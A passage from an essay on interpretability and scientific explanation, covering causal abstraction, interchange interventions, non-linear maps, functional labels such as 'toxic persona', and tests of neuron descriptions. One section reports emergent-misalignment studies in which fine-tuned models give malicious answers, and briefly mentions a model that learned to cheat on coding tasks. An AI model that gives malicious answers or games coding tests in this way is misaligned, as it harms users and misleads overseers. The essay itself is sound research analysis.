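2. Run it on the source input, 1000. The first pair no longer matches, and the first two neurons have the values 1 and 0.
3. Run it on the original input again, but set the first two neurons to 1 and 0. The last two also have the values 1 and 0, so p = q = 1 and y = 0, which is "yes".
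4. Make the same change in the algorithm. On the original input B₁ is "match" and B₂ is "no match". Replacing B₁ with its value on the source gives two pairs that don't match, so the answer is "yes".
5. Compare the answers. Here they agree.

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm determines in advance what the answer should be after the swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the source is always the same as the original input, the score is ordinary accuracy. The number of possible swaps grows quickly. When Geiger and colleagues used three shapes instead of two values, there were 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to swap one variable and 531,441 ways to swap both from separate sources. For larger networks, researchers test a sample of the swaps.

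A network can answer every question correctly and still score badly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second system with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂, so swapping D₁ never changes the output. But if D₁ stands for B₁, then under the algorithm the output should change whenever the first pair matches in only one of the original and source inputs, which is true of 128 of their 256 combinations. The system therefore scores 50 percent, although it gets all 16 inputs right.

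A more elaborate map from D₁ and D₂ to B₁ and B₂ raises the score to 100 percent without changing the system. Let B₁ be D₁ as before, and let B₂ be "match" when D₁ and D₂ are equal, which gives B₂ the correct value on every ordinary run. To swap B₁, we translate D₁ and D₂ into B₁ and B₂, replace B₁, and translate back. The system then always produces the output that the algorithm requires. But translating back sets D₂ to "yes" exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal, so the map now performs the comparison that we meant to find inside the system.

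### Why researchers allow rotations

Some recoding seems unavoidable, because trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and others trained a network on the same task and found no grouping of neurons that matched the algorithm. They did find a match after rotating the activations of a layer, so that each new coordinate mixed several neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation step by step until the network's answers after swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

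No linear recoding, including a rotation, would have worked for the second system above. With a linear map, the change that a swap makes depends only on the difference between the source's activations and the original's. If we write the activations as pairs (D₁, D₂), swapping B₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should turn "yes" into "no", while swapping it from (1, 0) into (0, 0) should turn "no" into "yes". The difference is (1, 0) in both cases, so a linear map would have to add the same amount to D₂ each time, and no single amount can produce both changes.

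Much interpretability research assumes that networks store concepts linearly, as directions in the activations. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption, and Geiger and colleagues left it out because it might exclude meaningful structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite an example of such structure in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so that no linear map can separate the two. They know of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model.

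### Thousands of explanations for one function

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

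They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network by itself and keeping the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is x₁ + x₂, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but AND if we count only 2 as "on". Both descriptions are true. The reading of the next layer has to fit the one we choose, but many combinations fit, as the totals show.

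Starting from an algorithm didn't identify a single mapping. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. They found such mappings for both algorithms, 159 in total, even after discarding any that a broader mapping included.

They then repeated the experiment on other logic gates and with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and less than 2 percent had exactly one mapping. These counts are low estimates for the larger networks, because the search covered only circuits that left out a substantial part of the network.

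Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped being significant after four gates. This gives some hope that language models, which use the same components for many tasks, also have fewer explanations. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They examined only its last few layers, of three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers did.

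On Bradley's view, the numbers are less of a problem than they look. Two of these explanations can both be true, as "or" and "and" were both true of the neuron above, and he would combine them. A conflict arises when a researcher claims to have found *the* algorithm the network uses. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions, so perhaps uniqueness is too much to ask. If uniqueness does matter, they doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would achieve it, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

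### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more damaging result. If the map between activations and high-level variables can be any reversible function, then almost any network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for that task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
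- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers in the right order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets a map recover the whole input from the activations, so it can work out the value of any variable in the algorithm. The third means that after a swap, the map can always insert activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore act as an enormous lookup table. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, since it relies on perfect information about the network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

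To see whether flexible maps can be learned in practice, they returned to the task with two pairs. They trained small networks with three hidden layers and tested three kinds of map against the algorithm that computes B₁ and B₂:

| Map | What it can do to a layer's activations | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pick out individual neurons | Generally the lowest |
| Linear | Rotate or reflect the activations | Falls substantially in the third layer |
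| Non-linear | Recode them in any way that a ten-layer reversible network can learn | Close to perfect in every layer |

With linear maps, a researcher would conclude that the network computes B₁ and B₂ early and that they are harder to find later. This pattern disappears with non-linear maps. The most complex maps also scored over 80 percent on untrained networks with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues found an even more striking result in language models, using the task from the GPT-2 circuit, in which the sentence about John buying flowers should end with "Mary". The algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger sizes ever learn the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100 percent on untrained models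 of every size, measured on examples held out from the maps' training.

An untrained model can't be using this algorithm, because it can't do the task. But its activations still differ between texts, so they contain information about who was named first. Presumably the map learned to extract this information and to insert activations that make the rest of the model output the right name. If so, the score measured what the map had learned.

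Even a flexible map has limits. One algorithm for the two-pairs task copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its score stayed near 50 percent with all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the non-linear map was too small to use it.

Simpler maps do better as a model learns. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later. Linear maps came close only once training was complete. So we can learn something about a network from how complex a map it needs, even when the best score is uninformative.

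Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. Linear maps could miss information that a network stores in other ways, but without a restriction on maps there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which are small programs trained to read a concept from activations. One partial remedy from that debate is to test the method where there is nothing to find, for example by running the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If a map scores 100 percent there, the same score on the trained model is little evidence for the explanation.

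### When a map tells us what a network represents

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem, including its odd conclusion. They see the theorem as a stronger version of an old objection by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that if computing only means having states that someone can map onto a program's, then almost anything computes almost everything. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this problem by requiring the mapping to respect causes and effects. The problem still arises under causal abstraction, which has this requirement.

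They reply that a network can implement an algorithm without being well explained by it. Even a contrived map lets someone control the network, because it specifies how to make the network behave as if a variable in the algorithm had changed. They think this is enough for implementation. A good explanation should also help predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training.

If a child solved the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, she should also manage with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If she fails with arrows, whatever state she was in when two faces matched didn't represent sameness in general. A lookup table built from shapes and faces can't be used to predict what happens with arrows, because it has no entry for them, but an algorithm that uses the network's own way of handling objects might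 be. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others, in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would succeed on changed versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

They point out that the contrived maps were hard to learn, and that even multi-layered networks failed to find them. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but Sutter and colleagues matched the other algorithms easily, and the maps for untrained language models weren't hard to learn either, so difficulty of learning is not much protection against contrived maps.

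They also concede that if we wanted to explain only one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time, we could hardly ask for more than causal abstraction provides, even with no restrictions on the map. This seems to concede too much. Someone who asks why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" may want to know whether it used Texas as an intermediate step or had memorised the sentence. If unrestricted maps are allowed, both algorithms could fit the same network, and the question would have no answer even for a single prompt.

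On one account, a part of a system represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can get it wrong. The "Texas" features meet these conditions fairly well. They respond to Texan subjects, and suppressing them in favour of the "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento". In that experiment, the features misrepresented Dallas as being in California, and the answer was wrong in the way we would expect from that error.

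Any standard that values accuracy above all has trouble explaining how a network can make a mistake. Imagine a network that follows the two-pairs algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. We would naturally say that it misrepresents those objects. But a slightly different algorithm, with the exception built in, fits the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network made no mistake. To say that it misrepresented anything, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well. Bradley's standard would favour the true link that includes the exception over the false one that omits it, so it can't by itself justify the word "misrepresents".

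### Strong links with flexible bridges

An interchange intervention tests a bridge and a link together. If the network gives an unexpected answer after a swap, either could be wrong, and a researcher who is free to change the bridge can always keep the link. Suppose a model says that the capital of Nevada is Sacramento. This should count against the rule that the model names the capital of whichever state it represents. But if the bridge is unrestricted, we could decide that the model's activations on this prompt represented California. The rule would then be consistent with any state capital the model gave, so although it covers fifty states and looks very strong, it would no longer rule out mistakes like this one.

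Adding detail to the base doesn't prevent this, because it gives the map more to work with. The complete activations usually determine the input, so a flexible map can compute whatever it needs from them.

Bradley doesn't discuss maps of this kind, but his idea of logical strength helps explain what is wrong with them. Given the theorem's other assumptions, "some map makes this network an implementation of the algorithm" follows from "the network solves the task", so it adds no information. "Some *linear* map does so" is a stronger claim, because it entails the first claim but doesn't follow from it, and it is false of the system with D₁ and D₂. Restricting the map to individual neurons makes the claim stronger still, and often false. To make the strongest true claim, a researcher should therefore look for the narrowest class of maps that still works.

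This reasoning applies to claims that some map exists. It doesn't count against a researcher who writes out a specific lookup table, because the table contains a lot of information, and by Bradley's standard more information always makes an explanation better. We therefore need a reason other than strength to prefer a short bridge to a long one.

The map from activations to higher-level terms for the Dallas prompt is much less flexible than the maps that matched untrained models. Adding or suppressing features is a linear operation, and Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups in advance. They still had some freedom, because they picked the groups by hand and amplified the features they injected, whereas a strict interchange intervention would have used the values from the other prompt unchanged.

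A harder test would keep the "Texas" group fixed and try it on questions that weren't used to choose it, such as one asking for the largest city in the state containing Oakland. If injecting the group led the model to answer "Houston", that would be new evidence that these features represent Texas. If the group affected only questions about capitals, it would be safer to say that the group makes the model answer "Austin".

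## Empty labels and lists of alternatives

Suppose researchers knew only that activating a certain group of features makes a model answer "Austin". They could still say that the model answered "Austin" because the group was active, and that any model with such a group answers "Austin" when the group is active enough. This link holds for every possible model, but only because it repeats how the researchers picked out the group, so it explains almost nothing.

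### Dormitive powers

Molière mocked empty labels in his last play, from 1673, in which a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power, and the examiners applaud. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* divides a modern version of this explanation into a base, that Jones took something with a dormitive power, and a link, that substances with dormitive powers cause sleep. "Dormitive" is a functional term, meaning that it picks something out by what it does, so the link follows from the word's definition.

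Bradley thinks there are two ways to move to a higher level, with opposite effects on strength. Suppose someone dies after swallowing cyanide. We could leave out some of the chemistry and say that every substance with a cyano group kills. This entails that cyanide kills, so it is the stronger claim. (It is also false, since a common form of vitamin B12 contains a cyano group.) Or we could say that poison kills. If "poison" is a functional term, Bradley argues, this is weaker than the claim that cyanide kills.

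Jerry Fodor thought higher-level laws were the stronger ones. In *Special sciences*, Fodor (1997) asked why we should prefer "pain leads to avoidance" to a law that lists the physical states underlying pain, "R₁ or R₂ or … leads to avoidance". He answered, "Prefer the strongest claim compatible with the evidence, all else equal." A list of the brain states found so far in humans and rats would leave out octopuses, so a law about pain seems to cover more cases than any list we could write.

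Bradley accepts something like Fodor's rule but denies that it favours functional laws. "Anything that activates μ-opioid receptors puts people to sleep" is a claim about the world, and adding a second type of receptor as an alternative makes the claim stronger. "Dormitive power" applies to whatever would cause sleep, even under different laws of nature, so "anything with dormitive power puts people to sleep" is true in every possible case and rules nothing out. Replacing "dormitive power" with a list of everything that would cause sleep in each possible world would make the claim very long but just as empty. "Pain leads to avoidance" would also be empty if "pain" meant only "the state that leads to avoidance".

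### States with several causes and effects

But hardly anyone means only that by "pain". Suppose we define it as the state that burns, cuts and bruises cause, and that causes wincing, avoidance and complaints. "Pain causes wincing" still follows from the definition. However, the definition also implies that a single state has all these causes and effects, which might be false. Burns might cause wincing through one process and complaints through an entirely separate one. If there is a single state, a drug that blocks it should stop both the wincing and the complaints, whatever the injury. And if a new kind of injury produces that state, we can predict all three effects.

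So a functional explanation can be informative even when its link is not. The information is in the claim that one state connects these causes to these effects, which we can state as a separate premise. Bradley himself says that functional explanations may be useful despite their weak links. Even an explanation that cites morphine's dormitive power has some content, since it implies that the morphine, not the late hour, put Jones to sleep.

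It also matters how close a label's definition is to what it is used to explain. Bradley takes "poison" to mean anything that causes disturbances in organisms. "Poison causes death" doesn't follow from that definition, and it is false as a universal claim because many people survive poisoning. "She died because she was poisoned" therefore has content that "she was ill because something made her ill" lacks.

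One test for any functional label is whether someone can identify the state without relying on the effect that the label is supposed to explain. For example, "poisoned" can help to explain a death if a laboratory can find the poison in a blood sample, but not if the death is the only sign of poison.

### Labels for features

The label "Texas" comes mostly from the texts that activate the features in that group. The label "say Austin" comes from the output, so "the model said 'Austin' because its 'say Austin' features were active" is nearly circular, like the explanation in Molière's joke. The feature diagram for the Dallas prompt avoids this circularity because it also shows what activated those features.

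Whether "refusal feature" is an empty label depends on how researchers found and tested the feature. If they searched for a direction that makes a model refuse when they add it, they can't explain a refusal just by reporting that the direction was active. That report could explain a refusal if they identified the direction by the requests that activate it, such as requests for help with weapons, and then found that the model complies when they suppress it.

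The label "misaligned persona" is a harder case, but researchers have studied it enough to apply the test in detail. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset of 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They argue that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens the features for malicious characters because those features make bad advice more probable. On this account, the characters' other habits come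 with them.

### How OpenAI found the toxic persona

If "misaligned persona" just means "whatever makes the model misbehave", this explanation is empty. Whether it means more depends on how Wang and colleagues identified the features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds features in much the same way as a transcoder. Theirs had 2.1 million features, which it learned from part of GPT-4o's original training data. They then narrowed these down:

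1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions that might draw out malicious answers, before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen across nine fine-tuned models.
2. They took the top 1,000 and added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations at a fixed strength, a technique called steering.
3. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, and found the highest strength for each at which no more than 10 percent of the answers were incoherent.
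4. From these they selected the ten with the strongest effect.

The most powerful feature, number 10 in the original ranking, is called the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. For example, when asked what it would change about the past, the steered model proposed more slavery. Subtracting the feature from fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

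The selection guarantees part of this result, because trying 1,000 features and keeping the ones that make a model malicious will always produce features that do so. It didn't guarantee that any single feature would be enough, or that the same few would work across models trained on different subjects. Subtracting features seems to provide separate evidence, since the detailed account of the selection mentions only adding them. But the label would fail the test if steering were its only basis.

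Wang and colleagues give five kinds of evidence for the name. Two concern the feature's effects, namely the style of the steered answers and the tokens it promotes, many of which relate to killing. The other three concern what activates it. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as captured wartime airmen joking about the places they had attacked. In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Among jailbreaks, it is most active on persona jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a lawless character. The researchers measured this with 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones. A random persona jailbreak activated the feature more strongly than a random harmless prompt about 96 percent of the time, and more strongly than another kind of jailbreak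 about 93 percent of the time.

None of these three descriptions mentions what the fine-tuned models do. "Strengthening the feature that is active on persona jailbreaks makes GPT-4o recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions" could have been false, so the label passes the test.

They also checked whether they could have found the features without the 44 questions, by ranking them on examples from the fine-tuning data instead:

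| Feature | Rank using the 44 questions | Rank using the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |

The four features that steer misalignment most strongly are all in the top hundred either way. Someone with only the fine-tuning data would still have to work out which of the hundred mattered, and Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well that would work without a test for the misbehaviour.

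Another experiment supports their account of why training strengthens the feature. When they added the feature to the original GPT-4o, the model's prediction error fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. The state can therefore be identified by its cause, without relying on malicious answers to unrelated questions, much as pain can be identified by its causes and not only by wincing.

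The link also has exceptions, so it isn't true by definition. When 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already substantially more active, but the models scored zero for misalignment. They began to misbehave when bad examples made up 25 percent of the data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and that model scored zero too. The claim "if the toxic persona feature becomes more active, the model gives malicious answers" is therefore informative but false as it stands, and it needs at least a threshold.

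### Finding the persona before the misbehaviour

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar comparison to four models with public weights. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in normal models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

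Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified the persona without using a misaligned model. Nadaf gave an ordinary model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The words of the response were identical, so any difference in the model's activations on them reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf extracted a few directions from many such differences and fixed them before the experiments on misalignment began.

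Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7 percent of the answers broadly misaligned. When Nadaf removed the chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, none of the answers were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the chosen directions to the untouched model raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4 percent as the strength increased, while adding a random vector had no effect.

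This is the clearest pass of the test so far, though it comes from one author's experiments on one model. It also has two weaknesses. Removing the directions stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have had no narrow lesson to generalise from. When Nadaf removed them only after fine-tuning, about a third of the misalignment disappeared. The rest may have other causes, or removing the directions later may be less effective.

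A label with content can also be wrong. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep personas distinct and stable. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its original answers when it plays various other characters, then checking whether the assistant still turns malicious. If "misaligned persona" meant only "the cause of the misbehaviour", the experiment couldn't count against that explanation.

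### Sandy and the birth control pill

The phrase "misaligned persona" also covers several features with different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it more likely to get facts wrong, whereas steering with the feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. Saying that a misaligned persona feature was active may therefore mean that the toxic feature *or* one of the sarcastic ones was active. Philosophers call such a statement a disjunction, and they disagree about whether it makes a good link in an explanation.

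Bradley's example is about Sandy, who doesn't get pregnant. Consider three explanations:

| | Base | Antecedent of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Sandy is a man | Sandy is a man |
| Disjunctive throughout | Sandy is a man or takes birth control pills | Sandy is a man or takes birth control pills |
| Disjunctive link only | Sandy is a man | Sandy is a man or takes birth control pills |

The second explanation looks clearly worse than the first. In unpublished work that Bradley cites, Weslake argues that most major theories cannot easily explain why, including those of Hempel and Oppenheim, Woodward, and Strevens. For example, Strevens's procedure seems to favour the longer condition, because that condition still entails that Sandy does not get pregnant.

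Bradley can say that the second explanation has a weaker base than the first. It also has a stronger link, so he has to assume that the base matters more, and he admits that strength in one might instead make up for weakness in the other at some rate. But he is committed to preferring the third explanation to the first, and many people would find the mention of pills pointless.

### Ways to exclude lists

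Strevens's remedy is to require cohesion, which means roughly that the different ways an explanation's conditions could come about must form one continuous range of similar causal processes. Throwing a rock at any speed above 3 metres per second meets this requirement, but "being male or taking a pill" doesn't, because the two prevent pregnancy in unrelated ways. *Cohesive proportionality* (2024) develops a related proposal that defines cohesion by how similar properties are, and argues that rival remedies don't work without cohesion.

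The similarity has to be between causal processes, not just between cases. A man who doesn't take the pill differs in one respect from a man who does, who differs in one respect from a woman who does, so we can get from one half of the disjunction "is a man or takes the pill" to the other in small steps without leaving it. The same is true of the four-input function, which outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1. For a language model, we therefore couldn't check cohesion from prompts alone and would need to know the circuits.

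Other philosophers would let explanations cite only natural properties, or only links that are laws. Bradley objects that "poisoned" is a useful explanation even though poisons have little in common chemically, and that philosophers disagree about whether explanations need laws. He adds that anyone who wants either restriction can add it to his theory. Franklin-Hall, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, proposes that good explanations give little information while citing causes that made the event robust. She leaves disjunctions for later work, and it's hard to see how this standard alone would exclude them, because a disjunction is less informative than either of its parts.

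Cohesion matters in practice because evidence about some of the things a label covers may not apply to the rest. Block's *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* describes how Fodor and Putnam persuaded most philosophers that a mental state such as pain can have many physical forms, and how Jaegwon Kim later attacked their argument. Kim compared pain to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on jadeite don't support claims about nephrite, so a law about "jade" may have much less evidence behind it than it appears to. Similarly, experiments on the toxic persona feature provide little evidence about the sarcastic ones, even if a single label covers them all.

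### Bradley's defence of disjunctive links

Bradley thinks the pills only seem out of place. Franklin-Hall had complained that long disjunctions barely indicate what actually happened, but in Bradley's theory the base does that, and it still states that Sandy is a man. He attributes the rest of the awkwardness to conversational norms. For example, someone who knows that Bill is at the pub shouldn't say he is at the library or the pub, even though it's true.

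To set aside the conversational rules, Bradley imagines an alien who knows nothing about human reproduction and reads a biology book. Chapter one says that men can't get pregnant, and chapter two says that women can avoid it by taking pills. The alien then learns that Sandy is a man. Bradley says the explanation surely wouldn't have been better if someone had torn out chapter two.

That seems right, but it's less than he needs, because the explanation might have been just as good without chapter two. "If A or B, then E" is equivalent to "if A, then E" together with "if B, then E". Adding the pills to the link is therefore the same as adding a second link. There is nothing peculiar about a second link, but it isn't used in explaining Sandy's case. "If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" also covers many cases, but presumably because every cough disturbs him in the same way. Strength depends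 only on which cases a link covers, so it can't distinguish a link that describes one mechanism from a link that joins two. Someone who thinks the difference matters also needs cohesion or something like it.

### Links that are true by arithmetic

True links about a network with fixed weights raise a similar problem because, as mathematical truths, they are all equally weak. Let W be a complete description of the network's weights and design, and consider the link

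if a network is as W describes and its input is in the set A, then its output is E.

Under Bradley's definition, any true link of this form is no stronger than "substances with dormitive powers cause sleep", even if discovering it took difficult research on a circuit. Removing detail from A can't make the link stronger.

Bradley's answer for Putnam's peg is that its link applies geometry to actual space, and space could have been different. The parallel answer here would be that the chips might have failed to do the arithmetic correctly. That is true, but it applies equally to every link about the network, so it gives no reason to rank one above another.

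One way to avoid this is to leave W out of the antecedent and refer to the model by name. "If Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a state and has to give its capital, it gives the right one" isn't a truth of arithmetic if the name refers to a model that could have come out of training with different weights. The link then rules out some of the weights the model might have had, and a link with a weaker antecedent rules out more. We already treat the conductor this way. "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" doesn't mention his brain, and it too might become a logical truth if we added a full description of his brain and the laws of nature to its antecedent.

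This restores the ranking, but the weights have to stay out of the base as well, or the link would again add nothing. Bradley, however, wants the base to be as informative as possible. The problem also returns when someone asks why the model follows the rule about capitals, because the answer has to cite the weights and its link will again be true by arithmetic. Studies of fine-tuning avoid this up to a point, because their links cover many models with different weights. But training is a computation too, and a link that specified all the data and every random choice made during training would be just as weak.

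The other solution is to ask how informative a link is to someone who can do only limited computation. For example, we might have the weights of a classifier with 60 inputs, each 0 or 1, and a computer that can run it a billion times a second.

| Link | Runs needed to check it |
|---|---|
| If the output is 1, the output is 1 | None |
| If the input is exactly this one, the output is 1 | 1 |
| If x₃ = 1, the output is 1 | 2⁵⁹, which would take about 18 years |

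All three are necessary truths if they are true. But someone with a day to spare could work out the first two unaided, and would need a shortcut to establish the third. We could therefore call a link informative, relative to a given amount of computation, if it lets us answer questions that we couldn't answer from the weights alone within that limit. This also better explains what is wrong with the dormitive power. That link is uninformative because anyone who understands the words already knows it, not because it is necessary.

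Bradley wanted to keep human limits out of the assessment of explanations, and this measure brings a limit back in. He could reply that, for a fixed method and amount of computation, whether a link is informative is objective and doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But the ranking would still change with the method. If someone wrote a program that proved the third link in one second, the link would stop being informative to anyone who had the program, though it would presumably explain the output as well as before. A reasoner with limited computation also needs explanations that are short enough to use, and logical strength doesn't take length into account.

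A fact can also be hard to work out without being relevant. It might take decades to determine whether the classifier outputs 1 for an even number of its 2⁶⁰ possible inputs, and the answer wouldn't explain any of its outputs. For comparing explanations of "Austin", it is simpler to leave the weights out and treat the link as a claim about a model that could have been different. Explaining why the model follows a rule does require the computational measure, along with a separate standard of relevance.

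## Generality weighed against accuracy and length

A single exception refutes a link stated as universal, and the more cases a link covers, the more likely it is to have one. Most general claims about large language models have exceptions, so researchers often have to choose between a narrow link that always holds and a broad one that sometimes fails. Bradley's preference for the strongest true link doesn't help them choose, because the broad link, taken literally, is false.

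### Descriptions of neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the high-scoring descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2. They read each description as two claims: that the neuron is active on every text that fits the description, and that it is active on no others. To test the first claim, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fit the description. To test the second, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those passages fit the description.

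Both claims were often wrong. On average, the neuron stayed inactive on 36 percent of the texts that fit its description, and half of the texts that activated it didn't fit. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The original scores did not predict performance in the new tests (the correlation was −0.1).

Huang and colleagues trace this to how the original scores sampled texts. Each score used five texts containing the neuron's strongest activations and five random texts. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The first five texts all contain "2000", so the description fits them. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts have only about a 0.5 percent chance of including it. The description can therefore get a perfect score even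 though half of what it covers is wrong.

Vague wording also makes a description harder to refute. More than 30 percent of the full set of descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron being described is inactive on "lasagne", nobody can tell whether the description is wrong.

Huang and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts. For example, they tested whether this would make a model completing "The year after 2023 is" give the answer for a different year. On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations matched the relevant words did much better, so the test alone doesn't explain the poor result. But changing a single neuron didn't change the model's answer as expected on any of the tasks.

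### Simplified models

Anyone who explains a network with a simplified copy also makes the general claim that the original behaves like the copy. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers they had trained to close brackets correctly. The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets, but about 75 percent accurate when the nesting went deeper than in training.

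Researchers simplified a model by keeping only the few directions along which the vectors controlling its attention varied most. With only four directions, the simplified copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences with familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it did considerably worse, although the original still did well. The copy kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for harder sequences.

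A different simplification, which made the model attend only to the single most relevant earlier bracket, erred in the other direction. The simplified model matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handled deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one attention head, the simplified and original models agreed on 75 percent of words repeated from earlier in a Java function, but on as few as 61 percent in other programming languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. So a simplification can work on one kind of unfamiliar data and fail on another, and testing it on the original data doesn't show where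 it will fail.

### Better tests of descriptions

Researchers now mostly describe features rather than neurons, and recent studies examine the tests as closely as the descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a neuron that is active only on pictures of pets. The test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

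| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit | Share of fitting pictures that activate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score, recall, is the same for "pet" and "animal" because it is calculated only from pictures that activate the neuron. The second, precision, is the same for "pet" and "dog". Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either, and only "pet" has a perfect score. In Bradley's terms, "if the picture shows an animal, the neuron is active" would be the strongest of the four links if it were true, but recall alone can't show whether it is.

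Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks on any scoring method. One removes half of the correct labels at random, which makes the description too narrow, and the other adds extra labels, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both cases. Only 5 of the 18 methods they examined passed. Recall alone failed, as did the combination of top-activating and random texts that GPT-4's descriptions had relied on.

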